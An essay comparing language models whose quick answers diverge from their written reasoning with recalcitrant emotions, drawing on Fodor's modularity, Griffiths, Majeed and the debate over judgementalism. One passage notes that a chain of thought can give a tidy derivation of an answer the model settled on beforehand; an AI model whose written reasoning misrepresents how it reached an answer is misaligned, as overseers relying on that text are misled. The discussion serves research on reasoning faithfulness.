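# Conflicts between fast learned evaluations and deliberate reasoning in language models

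## What it means for a fast evaluation to conflict with reasoning

Large language models can give one answer to a question when they have to answer at once and a different answer after writing out their reasoning. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied a similar mismatch in people, but it is not obvious how similar the two are.

A person may fear a neighbour's dog even though she has known it for years and believes it is harmless. Her pulse still climbs when it comes to the gate. Philosophers call this a recalcitrant emotion, one that persists even though the person sincerely judges that it does not fit its object. A language model's first guess can also conflict with its reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 immediately guesses "2" on a simple question but reaches "3" by step-by-step reasoning. In a harder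 example, from a 2024 mathematics competition, the guess is about 20 and the reasoned answer is 211, which is correct.

In both cases, a quick verdict disagrees with a considered one. But the frightened person still feels the fear while judging that there is no danger, whereas the model answers "2" in a run without reasoning and "3" in a separate run with it. The two answers alone therefore don't show that any of the evaluation behind the "2" remained once the reasoning had reached "3". Finding that out requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model between question and answer.

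### From question to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer changes them according to its weights, which are numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed while people use the model.

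A layer has two parts, attention and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each position i, the layer computes a "query" vector qᵢ, and for each position j, a "key" vector kⱼ and a "value" vector vⱼ. The score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, measures how relevant position j is to position i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position i receives the sum of the value vectors multiplied by these weights. In models that generate text, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

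Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after layer ℓ the vector is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Mₗ

where Aₗ is the contribution of attention and Mₗ that of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. At the top of the stack, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, a last step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw from the likely ones. That whole trip through the layers is one forward pass. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again for the next.

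A single forward pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer question makes the computation wider but never deeper. The only way to get more depth is to produce a token and feed it back in. A chain of thought, the text of a model's written reasoning, can therefore add computation as well as show the reader the reasoning. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it runs about 500 passes first, and each can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a formal version of this point: with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, including step-by-step problems that a single pass cannot.

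Because of the causal mask, the vectors at the question's positions cannot draw on the reasoning that follows. Whatever the network extracts from the question at those positions therefore stays unchanged throughout the chain of thought, and every later pass can attend to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether later passes use it.

Almost any language model will write a chain of thought if the user asks for one. Developers train a reasoning model to write one before answering, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding correct answers instead of teaching it to follow reasoning examples that people had selected. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports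 that the reward on mathematics and coding problems was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Such a reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether the text before it describes how the model reached that answer.

Some models can answer either quickly or after deliberate reasoning. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang et al., 2025) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, each of which has a thinking mode for multi-step problems and a non-thinking mode for rapid responses in a single network.

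Vision-language models take images as well as text. In a common design, an image encoder, a separate network that developers usually train beforehand, divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. A small connecting network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the question. The encoder runs once, before the model writes anything. While reasoning, the model can attend to the picture's vectors repeatedly, but it cannot rerun the encoder unless the developers add a tool that crops or enlarges the image and encodes it again.

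### Divergence, persistence and plain error

A fast evaluation is the answer, classification or preference that a model reaches from its input before it writes any reasoning. Deliberate reasoning is reasoning that the model writes out step by step and can read back before it answers. This distinction resembles the one in dual-process theories in psychology between fast, automatic Type 1 processes and slow, effortful Type 2 processes. For models, however, the distinction depends on whether there is written text between the question and the answer, which an observer can check, and not on effort.

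*Divergence* means that the fast evaluation and the reasoned answer differ, whichever one determines the final answer. In the DeepSeek example, the final answer followed the reasoning. *Persistence* is the stronger condition in which the fast evaluation still determines the final answer despite contrary reasoning or instructions. Suppose a vision-language model receives a picture of a chicken with three legs, writes that it can count three, and then answers "two". The expectation that chickens have two legs, learned in training, has overridden the model's count. Persistence can also occur without a chain of thought. For example, the same model could answer "two" immediately after an instruction to disregard what chickens normally look like.

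Neither term implies that the reasoning is right. A divergence also occurs when the first answer is correct and a long chain of thought leads to a wrong one.

These terms don't fit the person with the dog exactly. Persistence in a model concerns the final answer, but a frightened person can act on her judgement and stroke the dog while still feeling afraid. The nearest counterpart in a model would be a divergence in which the answer follows the reasoning but some trace of the fast evaluation stays active inside the network, which nobody could detect from the answer alone.

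Most wrong answers involve no conflict. If a user asks for the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the training data, the model may well give a date, and it will almost certainly be wrong, but nothing in the model favours the right answer. An error of this kind can look identical to one that involves a conflict. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the linguistic distinction between competence, what a speaker is able to do, and performance, what she does on a particular occasion. People make mistakes when memory or attention fails them, and few would conclude that they lack the underlying ability. Millière and Buckner suggest that some errors by language models likewise do not settle whether the competence is missing. They also stress that a good score may come from memorised patterns rather than the ability being tested. To establish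 a conflict, a researcher therefore needs independent evidence that the model had the means to get the question right, such as a correct answer under another prompt or a correct step in its own working.

A model's direct answer may differ clearly from its reasoned one only because answering directly allows too little computation. A model asked to multiply two six-digit numbers without showing any working will often get the answer wrong, but it may get it right if it can write out the multiplication. A single pass has too few steps for the calculation, so the model outputs its best approximation. A learned habit need not have interfered with the arithmetic. In the dog case, by contrast, the person has already reached the judgement and remains afraid.

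### Three comparisons that can reveal a conflict

The most common test compares a model's direct answer, given without a chain of thought, with the answer it gives after reasoning. To get a direct answer, Dang and colleagues replace the model's reasoning with one sentence saying that it will answer without further thought. They then insert the marker that ends the reasoning and let the model continue from the word "Answer". A single direct answer could be due to the prompt's wording or random sampling, so they collect 64 for each question, using several templates, and measure how far these are from the reasoned answer. For numerical questions, they use the average absolute difference. For multiple-choice questions, they use the share of direct answers that differ from the reasoned one. If the reasoned answer was C and the direct answers were 48 Bs and 16 Cs, the distance would be 48/64, or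 0.75.

The comparison works only if the model gives its direct answer without reasoning first. Switching a model to its non-thinking mode does not guarantee this, because the model may leave the space for reasoning empty and then reason in the visible reply. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) calls such replies "implicit reasoning". A researcher who counts them as fast evaluations will understate or miss the gap between direct and reasoned answers.

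A researcher can also compare what a model does with what it was told to do, or with what it says it judges to be true or right. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first comparison, in which Qwen3-8B, set to its non-thinking mode, still breaks off with "Wait" and begins to correct itself. The habit that persists despite the instruction in this example is reasoning. For the second comparison, imagine a model that tells a user that an applicant's name has no bearing on merit, then ranks identical applications differently according to the name. This comparison is the closest to the dog case, because behaviour contradicts a stated judgement, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The definition of recalcitrant emotion requires a sincere judgement, and we have ordinary ways of telling whether a person means what she says. A model's statement may be just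 the kind of sentence its training rewarded, in which case the mismatch is between two habits of output rather than between a habit and a judgement.

Finally, researchers can compare the written text with the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to each token. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations, such as which option the model will choose. If a probe could read the eventual answer before the first word of reasoning, and the chain of thought then treated the question as open, the text would be a poor guide to how the model reached the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) lists two assumptions behind any attempt to interpret a model through its chain of thought: that the text reflects the process that led to the answer, and that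 its steps are explicit and reliable enough for an outside checker to reach the same answer from them. A chain of thought can satisfy only the second, for example when it gives a sound derivation of an answer that the model settled on without it.

A probe may find information that plays no part in producing the model's answer. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. To show that the information does play a part, researchers have to intervene on the model. For example, they can steer it by adding a chosen direction to its activations, then check whether the output changes.

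### The same weights, and no implied feeling

In an ordinary transformer, the same weights produce both the fast evaluation and the reasoning, so a difference between a model's quick and considered answers is not, on its own, evidence of two systems. The input also changes, because by the time a reasoning model answers, the text before the answer includes its own working. Wang and colleagues point out that even models with separate thinking and non-thinking modes encode both in the same feed-forward parameters, the weights of the MLPs. They suspect that this sharing is partly why behavior from each mode shows up in the other. This design is common but not necessary, and they go on to build a variant with separate MLPs for each mode and shared attention. Within a single set of weights, some parts may still do more of one job than the other, and whether any part is unable to use information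 held elsewhere is a further question.

The word "evaluation" also covers more in the dog case than it may in a model's. The person feels afraid, with a racing pulse and an urge to step back. A model's fast evaluation may be only the number 2. When the evaluation is a preference, "preference" means only that the model tends to choose one option over another.

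## Why some emotions resist belief: modules and cognitive impenetrability

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson (2003) call an emotion recalcitrant when it exists "despite the agent's making a judgment that is in tension with it". Examples include fear of a dog one judges harmless and anger at a colleague whose remark one knows was not offensive. Most of the philosophical debate has been about this conflict, particularly whether it makes the person irrational. In a post on the iCog blog, Raamy Majeed argues that this debate neglects the emotions' resistance to change, which is why they are called recalcitrant.

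Majeed asks the reader to imagine judging that flying is safe but feeling afraid as the plane takes off. In one version, the passenger notices that her fear conflicts with her judgement, and the fear fades. In the other, she keeps telling herself "I know this is safe" and stays afraid. Both versions involve a conflict, but Majeed would count only the fear that stays as recalcitrant. That fear need not last long, since all emotions pass, but while it lasts the judgement doesn't shift it. A theory therefore has to explain both how a fear and a contrary judgement can occur together and why the judgement has so little effect even while the person is attending to it.

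Some philosophers answer that the process that produces the fear has no access to the judgement, an idea they take from Jerry Fodor's account of perception.

### Modules and the Müller-Lyer lines

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor pictured the mind as working in stages. Sense organs turn light or sound into signals, "input systems" infer from those signals what is out in the world, and "central systems" use the results to form beliefs. When a woman looks at a red cube, her visual system works out from the pattern on her retina that a red cube is in front of her, and central systems then settle whether she believes it. Fodor argued that input systems are modules and central systems are not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Philip Robbins and Zoe Drayson set out his nine marks of a module:

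1. It is specific to a domain, such as faces or the grammar of sentences.
2. Its operation is mandatory. An English speaker can't choose to hear English as mere noise.
3. The rest of the mind has limited access to its intermediate steps. A listener is aware of what a sentence means but not of the stages by which she arrived at the meaning.
4. It is fast, which for Fodor means about half a second or less.
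5. It is informationally encapsulated. While it works, it cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind.
6. Its outputs are shallow. Vision might deliver the category "dog" or "chair", but not "proton".
7. It has a fixed neural architecture, with circuits dedicated to its task.
8. It breaks down in characteristic ways. Brain damage can remove the ability to recognise faces in someone whose thinking is otherwise normal.
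9. It develops at a characteristic pace, as language does in children, who typically produce single words at around 12 months.

A system counts as a module if it has most of these marks to an appreciable degree, but some marks matter more than others. Fodor treated encapsulation as more or less essential, and it helps explain several of the others. A system that uses few facts can finish quickly, and one that ignores a person's goals will run whether she wants it to or not. Fodor denied that belief formation is modular because he thought it wasn't encapsulated. Almost anything a person knows could bear on whether a belief is true (botany might, in principle, constrain astronomy), so the systems that settle beliefs need wide access to what she knows.

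The standard illustration of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, pointing inwards on one line and outwards on the other. The lines look unequal even after a viewer measures them and is convinced that they match. Fodor's explanation is that her visual system can't use the measurement.

The ruler test supports cognitive impenetrability, which is a narrower claim than encapsulation. It suggests that what the viewer believes about the lines doesn't alter how they look. Zenon Pylyshyn called a system cognitively impenetrable if a person's beliefs and goals cannot directly influence it. An encapsulated system is also closed to outside information other than beliefs, such as input from another sense. If a low hum made one of the Müller-Lyer lines look longer, the illusion would still persist after the viewer measured the lines, so vision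 would still be impenetrable, but it would not be encapsulated because it would be drawing on hearing.

The McGurk effect may be a real example of this. When a film shows a speaker's lips forming "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", people hear "da". Speech perception could be unaffected by belief and still use visual information. A defender of Fodor can reply that a single system processes speech, using both sounds and lip movements as inputs. This reply is reasonable for speech but harder to extend to other cases. People who see one flash accompanied by two beeps report two flashes, and Robbins and Drayson see no plausible candidate for one specialised system that processes both flashes and beeps. So although encapsulation entails impenetrability, a system can be impenetrable without being encapsulated.

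Researchers still disagree about whether even vision is impenetrable. One difficulty, which also affects research on emotions, is telling whether a belief has changed a perception or a fear, or only the person's report of it. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than did people who had thrown a light one. When researchers in a follow-up study told participants to go only by how things looked, the effect did not appear, which suggests that the effort had changed people's judgments and not what they saw.

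### Griffiths's explanation

The philosopher Paul Griffiths applied these ideas to emotions in 1990 and 1997. He held that surprise, fear, anger, disgust, sadness and joy are "affect programs", evolved patterns of response that unfold without conscious direction. When the fear program runs, a person's heart speeds up, she sweats, her face and voice change, and her hormone levels shift. Griffiths considered this pattern to be the emotion itself.

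According to Aliffi (2014), in *Griffiths' psychoevolutionary theory of basic emotions*, two systems can set off an affect program. The high-level cognitive system works with beliefs and goals that people can put into words. Through this system, someone can frighten herself by thinking about everything that might go wrong with her plans. The automatic appraisal mechanism works from perception and has its own memory for the kinds of stimuli that call for an emotional response.

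Griffiths's main example is a person who fears earthworms while believing that they are harmless. Suppose she turns over some soil and finds one. Her appraisal mechanism receives perceptual information about the worm, matches it to a class of stimuli in its memory and triggers the fear program. A separate process uses what she knows about worms to form the belief that this one can't hurt her. The appraisal mechanism has no access to that belief, so the fear program runs anyway. She shows every symptom of fear while sincerely denying that she is in danger.

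This explanation does not require her to hold a hidden belief that worms are dangerous, as a theory that equated fear with a judgement of danger might. It also suggests why such a mechanism would have evolved. An animal that wrongly believes itself safe may fail to react to a real threat and die. A quick appraisal that ignores belief causes some needless fear but occasionally saves the animal's life.

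Griffiths also held that the mechanism learns, which raises the question of where it stores what it has learned. Someone who was once violently sick after eating spoiled food may feel disgust at the same food even when she knows it is fresh. If the learned association were stored among her beliefs, the mechanism would be drawing on them and would not be encapsulated. Aliffi therefore argues that Griffiths needs a separate store, and she describes its contents using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between implicit and explicit representations. An implicit representation is a disposition to pass from one state to another, for example from the sight of a snake to fear, and it influences later processing only through that transition. The belief that snakes are dangerous is an explicit representation, which can also be used in planning a walk or warning a child. Someone could therefore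 give up the belief that snakes are dangerous and still be disposed to fear them.

Griffiths's explanation still doesn't quite fit recalcitrant fear. Majeed points out in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* that Griffiths describes fear that occurs without a judgement of danger, whereas recalcitrant fear occurs despite a judgement of safety. This seems easy to fix, since a mechanism with no access to judgements won't respond to a judgement of safety either.

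Aliffi raises a more fundamental objection. Griffiths argues that the appraisal mechanism is probably encapsulated because encapsulation best explains why recalcitrant emotions occur. But the woman's fear of the earthworm is evidence only that her beliefs don't affect the mechanism. She would be just as frightened if it took in other kinds of outside information, as speech perception seems to take in the sight of moving lips. Impenetrability explains her fear as well as encapsulation does and assumes less.

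### Recalcitrance in degrees

In his iCog post, Majeed keeps the central idea but drops the surrounding theory, in which Griffiths divided emotions into three classes. On Griffiths's account, affect programs are more or less impenetrable to belief, while "higher cognitive emotions", such as jealousy and shame, are open to it. The rest, such as romantic love, are social constructions that he described as essentially pretences. Critics complained that this splits emotion into too many unrelated things. The theory also has trouble with jealousy, which can resist belief as strongly as fear does. One of Majeed's examples of a recalcitrant emotion is jealousy of a partner's friend despite believing that the friend has no interest in the partner.

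Majeed thinks that critics who rejected the whole account because of its classification also rejected something useful. He proposes that emotions are recalcitrant *to the extent that* they are cognitively impenetrable, and he takes no position on which emotions are basic or what emotions are. The same kind of emotion can arise in different ways. Even Griffiths allowed that thinking can set off an affect program, so belief may be able to change one episode of fear but not another. Impenetrability also comes in degrees. A plane passenger's fear is penetrable if it fades as soon as she thinks about it and largely impenetrable if it persists anyway, and many passengers' fears will be somewhere between.

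This proposal could easily become circular. If the only evidence that a fear is impenetrable is that judgement doesn't change it, then saying "it persists because it is impenetrable" does little more than restate that it persists. The proposal needs an independent way to predict which emotions will resist belief, and Majeed looks for one in experiments on how emotions arise.

Psychologists distinguish emotions that arise "bottom-up", from perceptible features of a stimulus, from those that arise "top-down", from an interpretation of it. *Individual differences in bottom-up and top-down emotion generation* (Kako, Rozenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the sight of a rattlesnake on a hiking trail as an example of the first, and a text message from a romantic partner that reads "We need to talk" as an example of the second. The message is alarming because of what the reader takes it to mean. Experimenters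 can produce top-down emotions with captions. In one study the paper describes, participants felt significantly worse when pictures came with captions that fitted them, such as a staircase labelled "where she broke her neck", than when the captions did not fit.

In *Bottom-up and top-down emotion generation*, McRae, Misra and colleagues (2011) tested whether the origin of an emotion affects how well people can regulate it. Participants used reappraisal, deliberately reinterpreting what they were looking at to change how strongly they felt about it. Reappraisal reduced negative feelings more successfully when they had arisen top-down rather than bottom-up. Majeed infers that bottom-up emotions behave as if they were impenetrable, "or at least" less penetrable than top-down ones.

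The weaker of those two readings is safer, because reappraisal could have some effect on both even if it succeeds more with one. Reappraising a situation also differs from changing one's beliefs about it. Someone who looks at a picture of a wounded man and tells herself that he is an actor may not believe it, and she need not think that her distress was misplaced to begin with. The experiment is therefore evidence about how far deliberate thought can change an emotion, but it applies to recalcitrant emotions only if the same limits hold when the thought is a sincere judgement. That seems plausible, but McRae and colleagues' comparison does not establish it.

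In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Processes in Emotion Generation*, Ochsner, Ray and colleagues (2009) scanned 20 women with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The bottom-up and top-down routes both activated the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats, but the bottom-up route activated it more strongly. The overlap is consistent with Griffiths's claim that different processes can trigger the same response. The difference in strength suggests an alternative explanation for some of the resistance to reappraisal, since a more intense reaction may be harder to reduce whether or not beliefs can influence it.

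The two routes are also difficult to separate in everyday life. Kako and colleagues wrote a ten-item questionnaire on how people's emotions usually arise and gave it to an initial sample of 149 undergraduates. The answers fell into two groups, one about thoughts and interpretations and the other about sights, sounds and surroundings. Scores on the two were moderately correlated (0.39), so people who reported more of one kind of emotion tended to report more of the other. A person's fear of a growling dog, for example, could come partly from the sight of the dog and partly from how she interprets the growl.

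### Fear that changes with therapy

People do get over phobias. If appraisal were wholly closed to belief, learning that spiders are harmless should not affect a fear of them, except by some route that bypasses belief. Against Griffiths, Aliffi cites a brain-imaging study of spider phobia by Paquette and colleagues (2003). The researchers scanned twelve people with the phobia and thirteen without it as they watched films of spiders and butterflies, then subtracted the brain activity during the butterfly film from the activity during the spider film.

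Before treatment, the phobic participants reacted with fear to the spiders and the comparison group did not. The phobic participants also showed activity in two brain areas that were not active in the comparison group. Paquette and colleagues interpreted the activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as an attempt to control the fear by thinking, and the parahippocampal activity as the automatic reactivation of memories that sustain the phobia. If they were right about the prefrontal activity, the phobic participants were trying to reason their way out of the fear while they watched, but they still felt it.

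The phobic participants then had cognitive-behavioural therapy over four consecutive weeks. They worked up from pictures of spiders to films to live spiders, and finally the therapist asked them to touch a tarantula. The therapy also included education meant to correct mistaken beliefs about spiders. By the fourth session, all of them could touch a real spider without reporting fear, and on a second scan their brain activity resembled the comparison group's.

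Griffiths hinted at a reply in 1990, when he suggested counterconditioning as a way to deal with such emotions. Repeated harmless encounters might build a new association inside the appraisal mechanism. This would change the mechanism's memory without any input from beliefs, so the mechanism would remain cognitively impenetrable.

To answer this, Aliffi has to show that the cognitive part of the therapy helped. The spider study can't show this, because all the phobic participants received exposure and education together. She therefore cites trials with other anxious patients, including people with agoraphobia, in which therapy with a cognitive component did better than behavioural therapy alone. She also cites Southworth and Kirsch (1988), who gave two groups of people with agoraphobia the same exposure treatment. They told one group that it was an effective therapy, and the other that they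 were still in a two-week assessment period before therapy began. The patients' expectations affected how well the exposure worked.

These results make it likely that beliefs contribute to recovery, but they do not show how. A patient who no longer thinks the spider will bite her may hold it for longer and look at it more closely, and so get more out of the exposure. Her belief would then retrain the mechanism indirectly, by changing what she does. Pylyshyn's notion of penetration requires the belief to alter the system's own processing more directly, in a way that makes sense given what the belief is about. Aliffi's evidence does not clearly distinguish between these two routes.

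The scans may also not have measured the fear program itself. Griffiths thought that affect programs probably depend on circuits in the hypothalamus and associated regions, but the activity that disappeared after therapy was in the prefrontal and parahippocampal areas. Aliffi takes its disappearance, together with the participants' reports, as evidence that the fear program had stopped running. That is a fair inference, but the activity might also disappear because a participant no longer needed to fight her fear or no longer called up old memories of spiders, even if some bodily fear remained.

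### Closed at the moment, open over time

Aliffi's own proposal fits both the stubborn fear and the successful therapy. She borrows a distinction that Paul Churchland drew in a debate with Fodor about perception. A system is *synchronically* penetrable if beliefs can change what it does almost immediately, and *diachronically* penetrable if they can change it over a longer period. She argues that the appraisal mechanism is only diachronically penetrable. The person with the phobia can't dismiss her fear by recalling that the spider is harmless, but she may be able to overcome it over several weeks, partly by coming to think differently about spiders. Majeed similarly allows that beliefs may come to penetrate emotional processing with training, such as cognitive-behavioural therapy.

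The proposal's claim that a judgement does not take effect at once has better support than its claim that beliefs *penetrate* the mechanism over time. Every recalcitrant emotion is evidence for the first claim. The second depends on the disputed reading of the therapy studies, and a defender of Griffiths can accept that therapy works and still say that exposure, rather than belief, changes the mechanism.

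Aliffi acknowledges that there is also no agreed point at which momentary change ends and long-term change begins. Pierce, Blair and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation occurs only during the late trial*, found a change within a single trial of an experiment. They asked participants either to view or to reappraise negative images, and then to rate how negative they felt. Reappraisal lowered the amygdala response late in the trial, with no sign of a reduction while participants were first viewing the picture. Even a fully penetrable response might show no early effect, because it takes time to think of a new interpretation. The delay is therefore not clear evidence of a first reaction that thought cannot reach, followed by a later one that it can.

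Adults in Western cultures are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. McCauley and Henrich, whose work Robbins and Drayson discuss in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take this as a sign that experience shapes the visual system. They add that this seems to happen during a critical period of childhood, and that the findings are not evidence that an adult's vision can still change in this way. The participants in the spider study were well past childhood, or at least old enough for therapy to undo an existing fear, so fear may stay open to revision for longer than the illusion does. Aliffi doesn't claim that every fear can be unlearned. If a fear of losing one's balance is innate, therapy might teach a person to reduce it without removing it.

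A language model's weights change only in training, so an instruction in a prompt cannot alter them. This limit only partly resembles the boundary around a mental module. On the modular account, fear persists because the judgement never reaches the mechanism that produces it. A model, however, computes its answer from input that includes the instruction. If it still answers out of habit, lack of access is not the obvious explanation, unless some component inside the network is cut off from the instruction.

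### What a closed appraisal might be good for

Ronald de Sousa argued in 1987 that it can be useful for emotions to disregard much of what a person knows. Anyone deciding what to do has far more information than she could review, so she needs to ignore what is irrelevant. But it is hard to see how she could know that something is irrelevant without first retrieving and considering it. De Sousa called this the philosophers' frame problem, after a related problem in artificial intelligence. Daniel Dennett illustrated the AI problem with a robot that sits beside a ticking bomb and uses up its time going through everything it knows.

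De Sousa's solution was that emotions make some things salient and keep others out of mind. A frightened person attends to the noise behind her and the distance to the door, and she considers running or hiding rather than what to cook for dinner. He thought emotions do this by temporarily imitating the encapsulation of perception, so that much of what the person knows doesn't enter her reasoning.

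Majeed accepts that emotions restrict the options a person considers, but denies that this requires encapsulation. Emotions feel good or bad and present their objects as good or bad, which is enough to draw attention to some things and away from others. A fear that arises from careful thought about a diagnosis narrows attention just as a fear of snakes does. Encapsulation would not produce this narrowing, because it cuts a system off from stored background knowledge but doesn't select among incoming sights and sounds or mark any of them as more important.

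Encapsulation, which keeps a person's beliefs from influencing an emotional process, might save time. Majeed grants this for a snake on the path or an oncoming car, where a fraction of a second matters. He doubts that it holds for most urgent decisions, because processes that use background knowledge can also be quick, and some decisions need that knowledge, as when Dennett's robot has to remember where the exits are. Encapsulation also doesn't save much mental effort, since beliefs can influence a process without the person stopping to think about them.

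Majeed concludes that encapsulation contributes mainly by stopping other beliefs from overriding what the emotion has made salient. He imagines a woman devoted to beauty walking down a dark alley at night. Her convictions about the good life would lead her to linger over the yellow light of a streetlamp on the wet pavement. But an unfamiliar noise frightens her, and because those convictions don't influence her fear, she attends to the noise.

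Encapsulation also protects mistaken emotions. Majeed describes someone whose upbringing has left her intensely jealous at the slightest possibility of infidelity. If her jealousy is encapsulated, she can't override it, even when it causes her great distress and prevents her from forming a close relationship. The benefit in the alley, however, requires only that belief can't cancel the fear at that moment. A fear that therapy could reduce over several weeks would have protected the woman in the alley just as well, so de Sousa's idea gives no reason to expect an emotion to be permanently resistant to belief.

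## Explanations of recalcitrant emotion that do without modules

In their iCog post, Griffiths and Majeed appeal to cognitive impenetrability, which would explain why both a recalcitrant fear and the Müller-Lyer illusion persist. But people assess the two cases differently. Someone who sees the lines as unequal has done nothing wrong, and it would be odd to tell her that she ought to stop. Someone who trembles at a dog he knows to be harmless seems mildly irrational, and it makes sense to tell him that he should either stop being afraid or reconsider whether the dog is safe. A theory that treats his fear as a kind of illusion explains why it continues but gives no grounds for criticising it.

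Judgementalism holds that an emotion is, or requires, a judgement, so fearing a dog involves judging it dangerous. A person who fears a dog he judges harmless would then be contradicting himself, which seems too harsh a description of something so common. Brady (2009), in *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions*, argues that judgementalism overstates how irrational such people are and that simple versions of the theories meant to replace it understate it.

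Explaining why an emotion is irrational is also a separate problem from explaining why it lasts. Grzankowski's *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions* describes a person who turns a corner, sees a large, brightly coloured snake and is immediately afraid. She backs away, recognises the pattern of a harmless species that mimics venomous ones, and calms down. Her fear isn't recalcitrant, since it yields easily to what she knows. But while she still fears the snake and judges it harmless, something ought to change. A theory could explain why some fears are stubborn without explaining what is irrational about this one.

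### Two judgements about one dog

Patricia Greenspan raised the standard objection to judgementalism in 1981. Suppose a rational woman fears Fido, a dog she knows to be lovable and toothless. If her fear includes the judgement that Fido is dangerous, she believes both that he is dangerous and that he is not. No rational person believes both, so this contradicts the assumption that she is rational.

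The argument assumes that contradictory beliefs always make a person irrational. Majeed (2020) notes in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions* that Grzankowski had already shown how judgementalists could deny this. Someone who doesn't know that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans thinks of one person in two ways, and can believe without any failure of logic that Eliot was a man and Evans was a woman. Perhaps the frightened woman also thinks of Fido in two ways, and judges him dangerous when she thinks of him in one way and harmless when she thinks of him in the other.

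The obvious reply is that she knows there is only one dog. Grzankowski answers with a thought experiment to show that people can be wrong about whether they are thinking of something in one way or two. Oscar sees the singer Pavarotti in a hotel pool. That night, without his knowledge, someone moves him to a planet that looks just like Earth and has an exact double of Pavarotti. After he has lived there for some years, his word "Pavarotti" refers to the double. He sees the double on stage, remembers the pool and concludes that Pavarotti swims and sings. He has mistakenly combined facts about two men, and he could not discover this by examining his own thoughts.

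Grzankowski doesn't think this saves judgementalism, though. The contradiction would return if even one rational person feared a dog and judged it harmless while thinking of it in a single way. Judgementalists would have to say that this never happens, and that people who believe it has happened to them are all mistaken about their own minds. That is hard to accept, since introspection must be accurate about such things at least some of the time.

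Judgementalism also has trouble explaining why the fear continues. On this view the fear lasts because a belief in danger lasts, but people usually revise their beliefs easily when they learn something new. Grzankowski allows exceptions for beliefs tied to a person's identity or deep commitments, though he doubts that many people have such commitments about the safety of a glass bridge over a canyon. Recalcitrant fear should therefore be rare, but it isn't. A judgementalist would need evidence that people often keep ordinary beliefs after those beliefs have been refuted, perhaps from cases of what the psychologist Steven Sloman calls simultaneous contradictory belief.

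### Fear as weakness of will

*How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (Benbaji, 2013) gives the example of Jane, who was bitten by a dog as a child and still fears dogs, even a little puppy that she knows can't hurt her. Benbaji argues that theories which reduce Jane's fear to a judgement, a desire or some mixture of these can't explain its irrationality without contradiction. In her view, philosophers who treat emotion as its own kind of attitude also fail to explain it, because they have modelled emotion's conflict with judgement on perceptual illusion. She instead compares the fear with akrasia, or weakness of will, in which someone acts against her own judgement about what is best.

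Suppose a man decides he should go to bed but then watches another episode of a series. He has a reason to watch it, since he will enjoy it, but he thinks he has better reasons to sleep. He is being irrational, but he doesn't hold contradictory beliefs. On Benbaji's account, Jane likewise responds to a reason, but an inferior one, perhaps that dogs have teeth or that one once bit her. The Müller-Lyer illusion is different, because the way the lines look to someone isn't a response to reasons.

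The comparison suggests that Jane's fear continues because a reason can keep its influence after better ones have outweighed it, just as the man still wants to watch the next episode after he has decided to sleep. But the enjoyment he expects is real, and it is harder to say what reason, even a poor one, someone has to fear a puppy she is certain can't hurt her.

Some fears may also arise too early for reasons to play a part. Majeed describes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's work on a fast route in the brain, from the thalamus to the amygdala, that can produce an emotion without conscious experience of its cause. If Jane's fear arose in this way, it would look more like a reflex than a bad decision. Benbaji could reply that the fear becomes a response to reasons if it persists after Jane has had a good look at the puppy. Her account would be in trouble if fears like Jane's did not vary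 at all with the considerations people could give for them.

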